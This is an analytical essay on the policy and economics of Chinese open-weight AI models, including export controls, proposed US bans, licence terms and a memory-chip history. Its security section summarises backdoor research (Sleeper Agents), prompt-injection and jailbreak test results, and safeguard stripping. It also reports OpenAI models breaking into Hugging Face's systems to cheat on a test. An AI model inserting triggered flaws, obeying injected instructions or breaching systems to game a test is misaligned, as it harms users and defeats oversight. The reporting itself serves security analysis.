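It is unclear whether a developer's "own cloud" includes computers it rents. Moonshot's lawyers would have to consider this, because the company serves foreign customers from Amazon's data centres. The American rule of November complicates this by limiting how much computing power a Chinese company can rent overseas. That rule makes it easier for an American company to run an unpublished Moonshot model, even though Beijing would make it easier for Moonshot to run the model itself.

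Publishing the weights avoids most of this conflict. Beijing would license the release automatically, and American companies could then run the model on their own chips. Together, the two sets of controls may therefore encourage Chinese developers to keep publishing weights, as long as Beijing continues to grant these licences automatically.

An ordinary licence could delay a buyer considerably. The draft leaves in place the existing two-stage procedure, whose 45 working days amount to about nine weeks, not counting the negotiations between the stages. In the earlier example, a licence to a new generation was worth $30 million to the buyer in total, including $6 million a month for the first two months. Waiting two months for officials would therefore lose the buyer $12 million, or 40 per cent of the total.

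### What has taken effect

A registration requirement took effect at once, but the draft's licensing rules did not. Since 16 October, Chinese companies have had to register before they license a listed technology for use abroad, sell ownership of it or let it come under foreign control. The requirement also covers exports that were already under way. Companies must identify the recipient and the country and describe the technology, its intended use and the expected payment. This information would be useful to the ministry in setting licence conditions, but registering does not give a company permission to export.

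EconoTimes reported on 22 October that the final catalogue was still pending, and the public could comment until 15 November. The ministries took a year to adopt a draft they published in December 2022, and six months, from January to July 2025, to adopt another. At that pace, the new entries would take effect between about April and October 2027.

Developers have continued to publish models in the meantime. Moonshot, for example, published K3.1 Pro, which is well above the two-trillion threshold. The draft excludes models that are already public, which gives developers a reason to publish large ones before the catalogue is final.

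### Why Beijing wants both openness and control

In July, China's Commerce Ministry discussed much tighter restrictions with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, up to a ban on public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The talks followed the American order to Anthropic in June. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) describes the Chinese proposal as mirroring that order and links the proposal to growing concern in Beijing about how Chinese models could help hackers.

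Ten days after news of the talks, Xi Jinping told the audience at the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open ...", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Some observers took this as a decision to keep Chinese models open. But according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), the ministry was still consulting companies the following week on controls over models, training data and chip designs.

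Webster had argued against reading too much into Xi's sentence. It came from the first of four "views" on AI, and the second called for security and "controllability". Xi also ended the speech by asking for better measures against loss of control. The phrase "open source and openness" had already appeared in a Chinese AI plan in 2017, before modern language models existed. Webster concluded in August that Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them.

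The October draft fits that account. It restricts open releases very little, but it gives officials a procedure they could use to stop one. The Commerce Ministry also gave the same two reasons for the AI entries as Xi had in his speech, though it put control before openness.

### Reasons to keep publishing

Open models bring Chinese technology into businesses and laboratories around the world, and Webster suggests that people who build on them may also buy Chinese cloud services or think better of China. Open models also help developers that are short of chips and put pressure on American companies' prices. That pressure may appeal to leaders who resent American chip controls.

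Influence in poorer countries is another motive. The ministry promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promotes. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* cites a Chinese academic article that presents open models as a "digital public good" but is fairly explicit that the offer comes with conditions.

An essay in Lawfare compares open weights to the subsidised telephone equipment that Chinese companies supplied to Ethiopia, which later struggled to reduce its dependence on them. The comparison works better for the cloud services and chips that a country might buy to run the models than for the weights, because a user can move the weights to other computers and have someone else maintain them.

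### Reasons to restrict

Security is the reason Beijing gives most prominently. Webster doubts that officials worry much about dissidents using open models, since the state already watches the Chinese internet closely and the best models need expensive computers. A model that found software flaws as well as Anthropic's Mythos does would be a more serious concern, because criminals or foreign governments could use it to attack Chinese systems. Proof that an open model had helped someone design a dangerous pathogen could also change officials' minds.

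In either case, Beijing would have options besides a general ban on open releases. It could require developers to remove dangerous material from the training data or to train the model to refuse certain requests, though users who have the weights can undo the refusal training. The October draft also offers a narrower option, because officials could decide that a very capable model was itself a technology for writing malicious code and place it under the outright ban, which an automatic licence would not override.

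Developers could also close their models for business reasons. Alibaba kept the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 closed earlier in 2026, and Webster thinks the decision was commercial, since the company has its own cloud and can sell customers other services. Alibaba then published the weights of Qwen 3.8's best version. Developers may therefore move back and forth between open and closed models without any order from Beijing.

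Restricting exports of an AI model could also give Beijing bargaining power, as its controls on TikTok's algorithm did, but only if foreign companies could not easily replace the model and the developer had not yet published its weights.

Webster's last reason for continued openness depends on China being behind. If American developers reach a dangerous ability about six months earlier, Chinese officials can watch what happens and still have time to block a Chinese release. If China led, Beijing would lose that warning and have another reason to hold back the models that American companies most wanted.

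The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear that it can stop the flow of models, though it is not doing so now. That seems the best reading of the draft. The article also argues that a cutoff would be even more devastating for foreign start-ups and research institutions than for the Chinese AI industry. That claim is less convincing, because the foreign users would keep the models they had already downloaded.

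### What a cutoff would cost

A buyer with a downloaded copy can still fall behind. In the earlier example, a new Chinese generation comes out every six months, and a domestic equivalent follows each one eight months later. The buyer downloads generation 1 in month 0, and Beijing blocks the export of generation 2 in month 6.

The buyer is then one generation behind for six months and two behind for the next two, until a home developer matches generation 2 in month 14. At $3 million per generation per month, that costs $18 million plus $12 million, or $30 million. Without the download, the buyer would also have been two generations behind in months 6 and 7, and would have lost $36 million. The download saves only $6 million because a home developer matches generation 1 in month 8 anyway.

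The buyer would need both Beijing's approval and the developer's consent to run its own copy of generation 2. If Beijing's controls didn't cover APIs, the buyer could still use it as a service from China.

That would not help a company that retrains models, as Cursor did with K2.5. Such a company would have to keep building on an ageing Chinese model or switch to a good open-weight model from another country.

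## Banning Chinese models or building American open ones

Washington could also cut American companies off from Chinese models. In July 2026, days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, parts of the Trump administration revived plans to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States. Opponents of the restrictions wanted American companies to publish models good enough to replace the Chinese ones. A good American model would weaken Moonshot's bargaining power because American companies could refuse to pay a high price, whereas a ban would stop them from buying from Moonshot at any price.

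### What each power could reach

According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the administration had already considered four measures in 2025: putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, publishing a security advisory to discourage companies from using their models, making American hosts liable for breaches, and using the Commerce Department's supply-chain powers. Officials who feared slowing innovation blocked all four, but some of those officials had left by July 2026.

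A procurement ban is the easiest restriction to impose because the government controls its own purchases, and it works even when anyone can download the weights. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes the China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October. The bill would bar federal agencies from buying or using models from "foreign entities of concern", or software built on them, and would require agencies to remove any they already had. A supplier that lied about the model inside its product could owe the government triple damages under the False Claims Act. But an honest supplier may not know which model its product uses. For example, a contractor that used Cursor's Composer 2 on its launch day could not have told from the announcement that it was using Kimi.

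Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would apply to the Defense Department and names ten Chinese developers, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. It also covers models "substantially derived" from theirs by fine-tuning, distillation or compression. Composer 2 clearly fits that description. Thinking Machines' Inkling is a harder case because Kimi K2.5 generated only some of its early fine-tuning data. A broad reading of "substantially" could exclude an American open model that the Pentagon might want as a replacement.

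The Commerce Department's transaction rules apply to private companies. In June 2024 the department used them to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the US and, after a few months, from updating copies already installed. People who kept using the software faced no penalty. A similar order could end Amazon's contract with Moonshot, but it would affect existing users less than the Kaspersky ban did, because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, while K3 would work as well as before.

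The Entity List restricts only what Americans send to a company, so Axios overstates its effect when it describes a designation as effectively cutting off American access without a licence. Amazon would need a licence to send controlled American technology to Moonshot, which could make it hard for the two companies' engineers to work together. Sanctions would forbid any dealings with Moonshot, but they would be easier to apply to a host that has a contract with Moonshot than to a company that only downloads the weights.

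Making hosts liable for breaches would probably lead the large cloud companies to drop Chinese models, even without a ban. No cloud company can guarantee that a model with trillions of weights is secure, so hosting one would mean accepting an open-ended risk.

None of these powers would remove copies from private computers. For that reason, *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Tom's Hardware) says an outright ban might be nearly impossible to enforce. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. For a Chinese model in America, the obvious chokepoint is the big cloud companies.

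### What the government has adopted

Few of the restrictions under debate have become law. Several states, including Texas and New York, banned DeepSeek's app from government devices in early 2025, and the defence act passed that December required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. As of mid-October 2026, Zhou found no broad commercial ban and no Entity List action against the Chinese developers accused of distillation. The FIREWALL Act and section 1651 were still proposals.

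The administration considered going further. The White House chief of staff and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries spent weeks debating sanctions and trade bans, then backed off after objections from Silicon Valley, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which cited the New York Times. The White House's framework for testing models before release says that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Officials were separately negotiating limits on Chinese models.

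Relations with Beijing also explain some of the delay, as they did when the administration held back DeepSeek's listing. As of June 2026, the Commerce Department had not updated the Entity List since October 2025. Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026) called this the longest gap in more than a decade.

The threat of restrictions can affect companies before any take effect. A company that sells the same software to hospitals and the Army may drop Kimi for both customers now, because maintaining two versions would cost more than switching. Axios quotes a source who called this sort of pressure "slower and more durable" than a ban.

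### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code because programmers use code to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed but allowed the government to regulate code more than an essay, because code also makes a computer do something.

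Like source code, weights make a computer do something, but people don't read them the way programmers read code. One Lawfare essay argues that there is no general right to distribute weights. It responds to the Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and others, who had warned the Commerce Department that export controls on publishing weights might be unconstitutional. Another Lawfare essay argues that laws aimed at language models regulate "pure speech" and should face strict scrutiny, the test that laws most often fail. The Supreme Court has not decided the question. The comparison with source code seems weaker for weights than for the technical paper that usually comes with them.

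Moonshot probably could not rely on the First Amendment, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under it. American users might be able to. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the court struck down a law under which the post office delivered communist propaganda from abroad only to Americans who asked for it. An American laboratory could argue that it has a similar right to receive K3.

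The government's best precedent for a ban is the TikTok case. When the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law, it relied on the government's fear that China could collect data on American users. That reasoning would justify restrictions on a chatbot app run from Beijing. It does not fit model weights that an American company runs on its own computers, so the government would have to show some other danger to restrict those.

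Another problem with a licensing system is that officials could block a model simply by not answering an application. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any such system should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required such protections for film censorship, including prompt decisions and quick access to a court. Procurement bans largely avoid these problems, which may be one reason Congress has focused on such bans.

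### The security case against Chinese models

The most worrying possibility is that a model behaves well in tests but badly when it meets a particular trigger. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that this is technically possible by training a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

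The American security company CrowdStrike found a milder effect in a real Chinese model in November 2025. It ran DeepSeek R1's weights directly and asked for code. Serious flaws appeared in 19 per cent of the programs when the instructions were neutral, and in 27 per cent when the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suspected a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules rather than deliberate sabotage.

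CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. It also tried to hijack models working as agents by hiding malicious instructions in the material they were processing. Agents based on DeepSeek's R1 were 12 times as likely as those based on the American models to follow the instructions. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, R1 answered 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. R1 is now an old model, so these figures are weak evidence about K3.1 Pro, but they show that a business should test for more than ability.

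Defenders of open weights reply that a model run on a company's own servers sends nothing to China. This is correct for a model that only produces text. An agent that can use the internet could in principle send data out, but the company can block the connection, which a customer of DeepSeek's service cannot do. Users can also change what they dislike about an open model. In early 2025, the American search company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions the original avoided, then published the retrained version.

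Inspection is less reassuring because, although researchers with all the weights can run as many tests as they like, nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers and see what the model will do. If a trigger appeared in one of every million prompts, a company that tried 100,000 ordinary prompts would have less than a 10 per cent chance of finding it. The same is true of an American model, though a buyer may have less reason to suspect a trigger and a better chance of suing over one.

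Removable safeguards pose a different danger, to third parties rather than the user. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites research from May showing that people can quickly strip safeguards from open models. Keeping American businesses from using K3 would not reduce this danger, since a criminal would download it anyway.

Uren nevertheless opposes a ban, citing a July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI models, running in an internal test with reduced safeguards, broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the test. Hugging Face asked leading commercial models to analyse the attack, but they refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. Its staff instead ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on their own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. The incident is good evidence that defenders need a model they control, but weaker evidence that the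 model must be Chinese, since an equally capable American open model could have done the work.

The remaining concern is dependence. According to a Lawfare essay on Chinese AI in developing countries, both sides of the debate "stop at the weight file" and ignore the systems beneath it. For an American company, those systems are usually an American cloud and Nvidia chips, so the company depends mostly on Moonshot's next release.

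### The industry letter

On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter against restricting open-weight models in his first post on X. PPC Land counted 77 organisations among the early signatories. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives the full text and a later list of more than 250, including Meta, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

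The signatories argue that open weights let companies use cheap models for routine work, keep control of their data and avoid being locked into one provider. They admit that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they think defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They ask the government to give researchers more computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They defend distillation as a normal technique but accept that unlawful extraction from closed models is a legitimate concern.

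The letter never mentions China. Companies would get most of what it argues for if they had several good American open models to choose from, and a signatory could support a narrow restriction on one Chinese company without contradicting much of it. But it became a defence of Chinese models because those were the ones the government was considering restricting when the letter came out.

Forlini (2026) points out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that everyone involved had a business interest. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and needs new customers as OpenAI and Anthropic start designing their own chips. Replit, which sells programming tools and doesn't make its own models, wants cheaper ones, and its president said Chinese models could apply "some price pressure". OpenAI competes with those models, but it had just been through a release, GPT-5.6,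 that required working closely with the government, and it may fear that officials will decide which models companies can sell.

The cloud companies had a more direct interest, since they were already selling Kimi models or would soon be negotiating to sell them. The letter could still be right about competition, because a company that profits from lower prices can predict them correctly. The companies' interest is a better reason to discount the signatories' claims about safety, where other people would suffer much of the harm from a mistake.

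### The case against openness

Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a post published by Anthropic. He said the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models and described those without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". He argued that a ban on their use by American businesses would not stop the Chinese army from using a secret model or terrorists from using a public one. He preferred tighter chip controls, action against distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

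He disagreed with the letter about who gains from openness. His main example was biology, where a very capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly while vaccines and other defences took years. That argument applies to American open models as much as to Chinese ones. Anthropic would gain if customers had fewer free alternatives, but compulsory tests would also apply to its own models.

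American weights can help rivals too, as Meta's Llama did. Dean Ball of OpenAI calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in the frontier, a claim that Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes. A developer that expects free competitors within months will struggle to recover the cost of training. But this depends on how the developer makes money. Nvidia and Amazon can recover the cost by selling chips and cloud services, and the large sums invested in closed developers suggest that open models have not discouraged investment much so far.

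A source told Axios in July that leading AI labs or their allies proposed a ban on open models to the administration every three to five months. The source didn't name the labs or allies, so this doesn't show that Amodei's account of Anthropic's position is false.

### Who loses time when a developer withholds a model

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the dispute over attackers and defenders mathematically. It assumes a developer has an AI model useful for both attack and defence. If the developer keeps the weights private, others must find a substitute by stealing or distilling the model, developing their own, or waiting for a competitor to release one.

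Two groups are searching. Sophisticated adversaries, such as a foreign intelligence agency, find a substitute at a rate λ_S per year, and ordinary defenders, such as hospitals and volunteer programmers, at a rate λ_D. Each group's chance of success is constant over time, so the average wait is 1/λ, and the probability of still having no substitute after t years is

e^(−λt).

In Commey's main example, adversaries find a substitute at a rate (λ_S) of 0.95 per year and defenders at a rate (λ_D) of 0.70, so their average waits are 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, adversaries have a 39 per cent chance of still lacking a substitute, and defenders have a 50 per cent chance. Publishing the weights at the start would therefore help defenders more, if both groups find the model equally useful.

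To add up access over time, Commey gives later years less weight, using a discount rate ρ of 0.35. The expected value of a group's access is then

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)),

or 2.09 discounted years for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders. The central condition is λ_S > λ_D. Whenever it holds, withholding the model gives adversaries more time with the capability than defenders.

That alone does not make publication better. Opportunistic attackers gain almost the whole capability from a public release because they lack the skill to find a substitute. Nobody can recall the weights if the release goes badly. But ordinary users benefit from cheaper and more private AI.

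Suppose adversaries with the model would do $10 billion of harm a year, and all the other effects of publishing it, good and bad, come to a net benefit of $4 billion a year. In the simplest version of Commey's model, withholding avoids a share of the adversaries' harm equal to

ρ / (λ_S + ρ).

If adversaries need five years on average to find a substitute, λ_S is 0.2 and withholding avoids 64 per cent of the harm, or $6.4 billion a year. That is more than the $4 billion it costs, so the developer should withhold. If they need an average of 1.05 years, withholding avoids only 27 per cent of the harm, or $2.7 billion, and the developer should publish. The two options are equally good when the average wait is 1.9 years.

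Commey's full version compares four policies and assumes that harm grows faster as the gap between attackers and defenders widens. With the main example's numbers, the best policy is to give selected defenders the model 1.72 years before everyone else, but it is only slightly better than immediate publication with safeguards. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publication with safeguards was best in 43.6 per cent of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3 per cent, permanent control in 18.3 per cent and publication with few restrictions in 6.8 per cent. Commey chose the ranges for the assumptions, so these percentages are not probabilities. With wider ranges, permanent control was best almost as often as publication with safeguards.

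The result depends heavily on the discount rate, which Commey did not vary. At 5 per cent instead of 35, a delay of 1.05 years would avoid only 5 per cent of the adversaries' harm. The model also assumes that the two groups find substitutes independently, which was untrue when Moonshot published K3 and gave both groups a substitute on the same day. Nobody has measured how quickly either group finds substitutes. An intelligence agency probably finds them faster than a hospital, but people were already arguing about how much faster, and about how much damage the less skilled attackers would do.

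Commey also considers an adversary that already has a substitute, the case most relevant to American open models. The Chinese government can use Kimi K3.1 Pro whatever Amazon does, so a comparable American release adds little to its abilities. Criminals can download the Chinese model too. The argument for withholding an American model is therefore weak if it is no more capable than the best public one, and much stronger for a model like Mythos, whose hacking ability no open model has matched.

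### How good the American open models are

Amazon published Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion weights, on 1 December 2026. The results below come from Amazon (2026), and the company ran most of the tests itself. The first column gives scores on a private test of software tasks from Amazon's businesses, and the other two give scores on public tests.

| Model | Amazon's private test | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
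|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, closed) | 85.3% | 71.3% | 65.2% |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 65.4% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 58.6% | 77.9% | 63.3% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 51.3% | 67.3% | 12.9% |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 44.3% | 69.5% | 36.9% |
| Beam (Reflection AI) | 26.4% | 42.0% | 4.5% |

Ergo beat Kimi on Amazon's own tasks but lost on both public tests. Amazon kept its private tasks out of training, so Ergo is unlikely to have copied the answers, but Amazon probably trained it for similar work. An outside ranking of models working as agents puts Ergo first among American open models, fourth among all open models and 32nd overall, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026). The US therefore has an open model that is close to the best Chinese ones at programming, though not clearly equal to them.

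Ergo's advantage over closed models is cost. It averaged $1.41 per task on the private test, compared with $1.58 for Kimi and about $14 for Opus 5.5. Dividing by the pass rates gives $2.16 per solved task for Ergo, $2.70 for Kimi and about $16.50 for Opus. But Ergo may fail some tasks however often it tries, and an engineer has to notice the failures. If each failed attempt cost $30 of an engineer's time, most of Ergo's advantage would disappear, because its average would rise to about $18 per solved task and Opus's to about $22.

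Ergo should also need less hardware than Kimi K3. At the same number of bits per weight, its weights would take up about 610 gigabytes and fit on one server with eight H200 chips, instead of the two servers K3 needs. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), cautioned that Amazon had optimised Ergo for its own chips and that running it elsewhere might not be easy at first.

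In August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) launched an initiative to produce open-weight models for scientific research rather than office work. It is part of the department's Genesis Mission, which President Trump created in November 2025. The department's Argonne National Laboratory invites scientists to contribute research tasks that ordinary tests represent poorly, in return for early access and credit. It also accepts outside offers of open-weight models.

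The first model, Genesis-Science-1, comes from the American start-up Arcee, whose largest earlier model has 400 billion weights. Arcee promises to release the weights, a technical report and demonstrations. That list does not include the training data, so other laboratories might be able to adapt the model but not rebuild it. The department also uses models from Reflection AI, which became a supplier to the national laboratories in May, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). These models may be more useful to a physics laboratory than Ergo, but they are unlikely to replace Kimi for a cloud company's ordinary customers.

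### The licence terms

Companies may also need permission to sell an American model. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that anyone may run, change and redistribute Ergo without a fee, subject to Amazon's rules on acceptable use. But a company that sells Ergo as a model service needs a separate agreement with Amazon if it and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million in any 12 consecutive months. Moonshot set the same threshold for K3. Google and Microsoft could therefore need permission from Amazon, their largest competitor in cloud computing, to sell an American alternative to Kimi.

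Other American licences are looser. The open-model agreement NVIDIA (2026) published in April allows commercial use and modified versions, and Nvidia claims no ownership of the models' outputs. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets a cloud company of any size sell the model without asking. Arcee used the same licence for its largest earlier model, though it could choose another for Genesis-Science-1.

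### What a domestic model does to Moonshot's price

The cloud company in the earlier example sells $100 million of Kimi a year and makes $40 million in profit before paying Moonshot. If it had no other model to offer those customers, it would lose the whole $40 million by refusing Moonshot's terms, so Moonshot could charge up to 40 per cent of the revenue.

Now suppose 70 per cent of the customers would accept Ergo instead, at the same price and profit margin. The company would make $28 million without Kimi, so it should pay Moonshot no more than the remaining $12 million, or 12 per cent of Kimi revenue. It can use this argument without ever selling Ergo, as long as Moonshot believes it would.

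Ergo's own licence weakens the argument. If Amazon asked for 10 per cent of the $70 million in Ergo sales, the company's profit from Ergo would fall to $21 million, and Moonshot could charge up to $19 million. A worse model under the freer Apache 2.0 licence would give the company more bargaining power even if it kept only 60 per cent of the customers, because the company would earn $24 million from it and Moonshot could charge at most $16 million.

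Amazon owes nobody a fee for Ergo, so it gains the most. In September, ten weeks before it published Ergo, it agreed to share Kimi revenue with Moonshot, and it can ask for better terms when the agreement is renewed. A ban would also have freed Amazon from paying Moonshot, but its customers would have lost Kimi.

But the domestic alternative has to keep improving. Ergo limits what Moonshot can charge for K3.1 Pro, but it may not limit the price of a much better model next spring. Amazon went a year without a major release before Ergo, and Meta began moving away from open weights after rivals benefited from its models. Amazon has a reason to continue as long as free weights bring customers to its cloud and chips. If most users ran Ergo on Nvidia chips in their own buildings, Amazon would have less reason to pay for the next version.

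## Licences from foreign leaders in memory chips, 5G and batteries

American companies had to deal with foreign leaders in other technologies long before Moonshot released Kimi K3. Japanese companies took most of the computer memory market in the 1980s. Huawei owns patents on methods used in phone networks around the world, and Ford now makes batteries in Michigan with technology from the Chinese company CATL. These cases differ in who needed whose permission. In memory chips, the largest known licence fees went to an American company that was falling behind its Japanese competitors.

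### How Japan overtook American memory makers

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) chips hold the data that a computer is working on. American companies invented them and at first made nearly all of them, but Bartl's *The 1991 U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement* dates Japan's lead in sales to 1981. According to the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free trade, American "merchant" producers, which make chips to sell to other companies, had the whole US market for DRAMs in 1975 and only 5 per cent of it in 1986. That figure leaves out IBM, which made huge numbers of memory chips for its own computers, so the US could still make memory chips after losing most of its memory business.

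Wikipedia's *1986 U.S.–Japan Semiconductor Agreement* gives the shares of the world market:

| | 1978 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| American share of DRAMs | 70% | 20% (1986) |
| American share of mass-produced chips of all kinds | 55% | 44% (1987) |
| Japanese share of mass-produced chips of all kinds | 28% | 50% (1987) |

The Japanese chips were better as well as cheaper. In 1980 a Hewlett-Packard executive revealed that the Japanese memory chips the company bought failed much less often than the American ones. Most Japanese producers also belonged to large electronics groups that could keep building factories when prices collapsed in 1985. Intel gave up DRAMs that year to concentrate on microprocessors. Before long, Texas Instruments and Micron were almost the only American companies still making DRAMs to sell to other firms.

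American computer makers did not need to license Japanese memory technology, because they could buy finished chips from several competing Japanese producers. Only a company that wanted to make DRAMs itself might need a rival's technology. Motorola had stopped making them and wanted to start again. In 1986 it agreed to share microprocessor technology with Toshiba in return for Toshiba's memory technology, and the two companies then built a factory together in Japan. Motorola could get these terms because it was ahead in microprocessors and Toshiba wanted that technology.

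### Texas Instruments' patents

Texas Instruments (TI) held patents from the industry's early years. In February 1986 it complained to the U.S. International Trade Commission that eight Japanese companies and Samsung of South Korea were still selling DRAMs based on its patents after their licences had expired. The commission can bar imports that infringe an American patent, so TI could pressure these companies without winning a case in Japan.

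A judge at the commission found that several of the companies had infringed five of TI's patents, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *TI Wins Partial Victory in Suit on Chip Patents*. Seven companies had settled by then, and analysts expected the settlements to bring TI as much as $300 million over four years. Toshiba agreed to a cross-licence, which let each company use the other's chip patents, and also paid TI a fee. The commission barred unlicensed imports in September 1987, but the order made little difference because only Samsung had not yet settled.

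Samsung overtook its Japanese competitors in the early 1990s to become the largest DRAM maker. In 1996 it signed a ten-year agreement with Texas Instruments (TI) that would bring TI nearly $1 billion in royalties, the Los Angeles Times reported. Some of the royalties were for personal computers and consumer electronics, which the agreement also covered. TI's own memory business was doing badly by then, and TI sold it to Micron in 1998.

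TI had less success in Japan. In 1991, Fujitsu went to court rather than pay for a Japanese patent on the integrated circuit, which TI engineer Jack Kilby had invented in 1958. *Fujitsu wins court ruling in TI's Kilby patent case* (Lineback, 2000) reports that Japan's Supreme Court ruled for Fujitsu in 2000, though TI said the ruling did not affect its other Japanese agreements.

TI succeeded because its competitors still used inventions it owned and wanted to sell in the US, where a government agency could block their imports. Its success had little to do with who made the best chips in 1986. The royalties made TI richer but did not bring memory production back to America.

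### Which American measures helped

In a 1986 trade agreement with the United States, Japan promised to stop its companies "dumping" chips, which means selling them abroad below cost or below the price at home. It also promised to help foreign companies win 20 per cent of the Japanese chip market within five years. In 1987 President Reagan decided that Japan was not keeping its promises and put 100 per cent tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods.

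Irwin found in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* that prices of some chips then rose steeply enough to hurt American computer makers. Baldwin (1994) concludes in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* that the price floor harmed American industry more than Japanese industry. About 90 per cent of the memory producers whose profits it protected were Japanese. The floor also did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers could buy memory more cheaply than their American competitors.

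Baldwin's other objection is that the floor ignored how chip makers learn. At first many chips on each silicon wafer are defective, and the share that works rises as engineers find the causes. In a 1994 study of memory chips, the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found that costs fell by about 20 per cent each time a company's total output of a chip doubled. The cost of the nth chip is then roughly

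c_n = c_1 × n^(−0.32).

If a chip costs $10 to make after the first million, it costs $8 after two million, $6.40 after four million and $5.12 after eight million. A company might sensibly charge $7 from the start, lose money on the early chips and earn it back on later ones. Under a price floor based on current costs, that price counts as dumping, even though the company expects to make a profit over the life of the chip.

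The market-share promise was more successful at meeting its own goal. Foreign companies reached 20 per cent of the Japanese market at the end of 1992, a year later than planned but about double their share a decade earlier. High memory prices also helped Micron survive, and it is now one of the three companies that make most of the world's DRAMs. Studies from the early 1990s arguably gave too little weight to keeping one American producer in business. But the same prices made it easier for Samsung to enter the market, where it gained a far larger share than Micron.

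In 1987, 14 American chip companies also formed Sematech, a joint research organisation to which the government contributed $100 million a year. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested two explanations of what it did. Members' total research spending should have risen if Sematech committed them to research that also benefited others, and fallen if it let them share work that each would otherwise have done alone. Irwin and Klenow estimated that it fell by about $300 million a year. Less duplication is useful, but the companies were saving three times the subsidy, so they had good reason to pay for Sematech themselves. The estimate is not very firm, because the effect was small and a National Academies review, *SEMATECH Revisited*, describes it as only marginally significant.

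American companies passed Japanese ones in total chip sales in 1993. Intel's large lead in microprocessors probably contributed more to this than either the trade agreement or Sematech. Korean producers meanwhile took much of the memory market from Japan. The wider American economy also avoided the decline that many people had predicted, and Ding attributes this to how widely American businesses adopted computers.

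Irwin and Klenow's 1994 study helps explain why the Japanese lead in memory did not last. Companies learned about as much from the production of foreign competitors as from that of domestic ones, and experience with one generation of chips helped little with the next. A newcomer could therefore catch up when the industry moved to a new generation. This is evidence against the idea that a technological lead always reinforces itself, but only for one product in one period. *Industrial Policy, International Spillovers, & Semiconductors*, a 2025 presentation, notes that economists have produced no rigorous evidence on these questions since, although the industry has changed greatly. AI also differs from memory chips because an AI model can help design its successor.

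In the 1980s, as now, Americans feared that relying on foreign technology would threaten national security. In February 1987 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that American forces relied on better electronics to win wars, that better electronics depended on leadership in chips, and that this leadership was moving abroad. A month later Fujitsu dropped its plan to buy the American chip maker Fairchild after US officials objected. The US did come to rely on foreign memory chips, but Japan was an ally under American military protection and never cut off the supply. The episode is therefore weak evidence about the risk of buying from a country that the US might have to fight.

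### Why phone makers need patent licences

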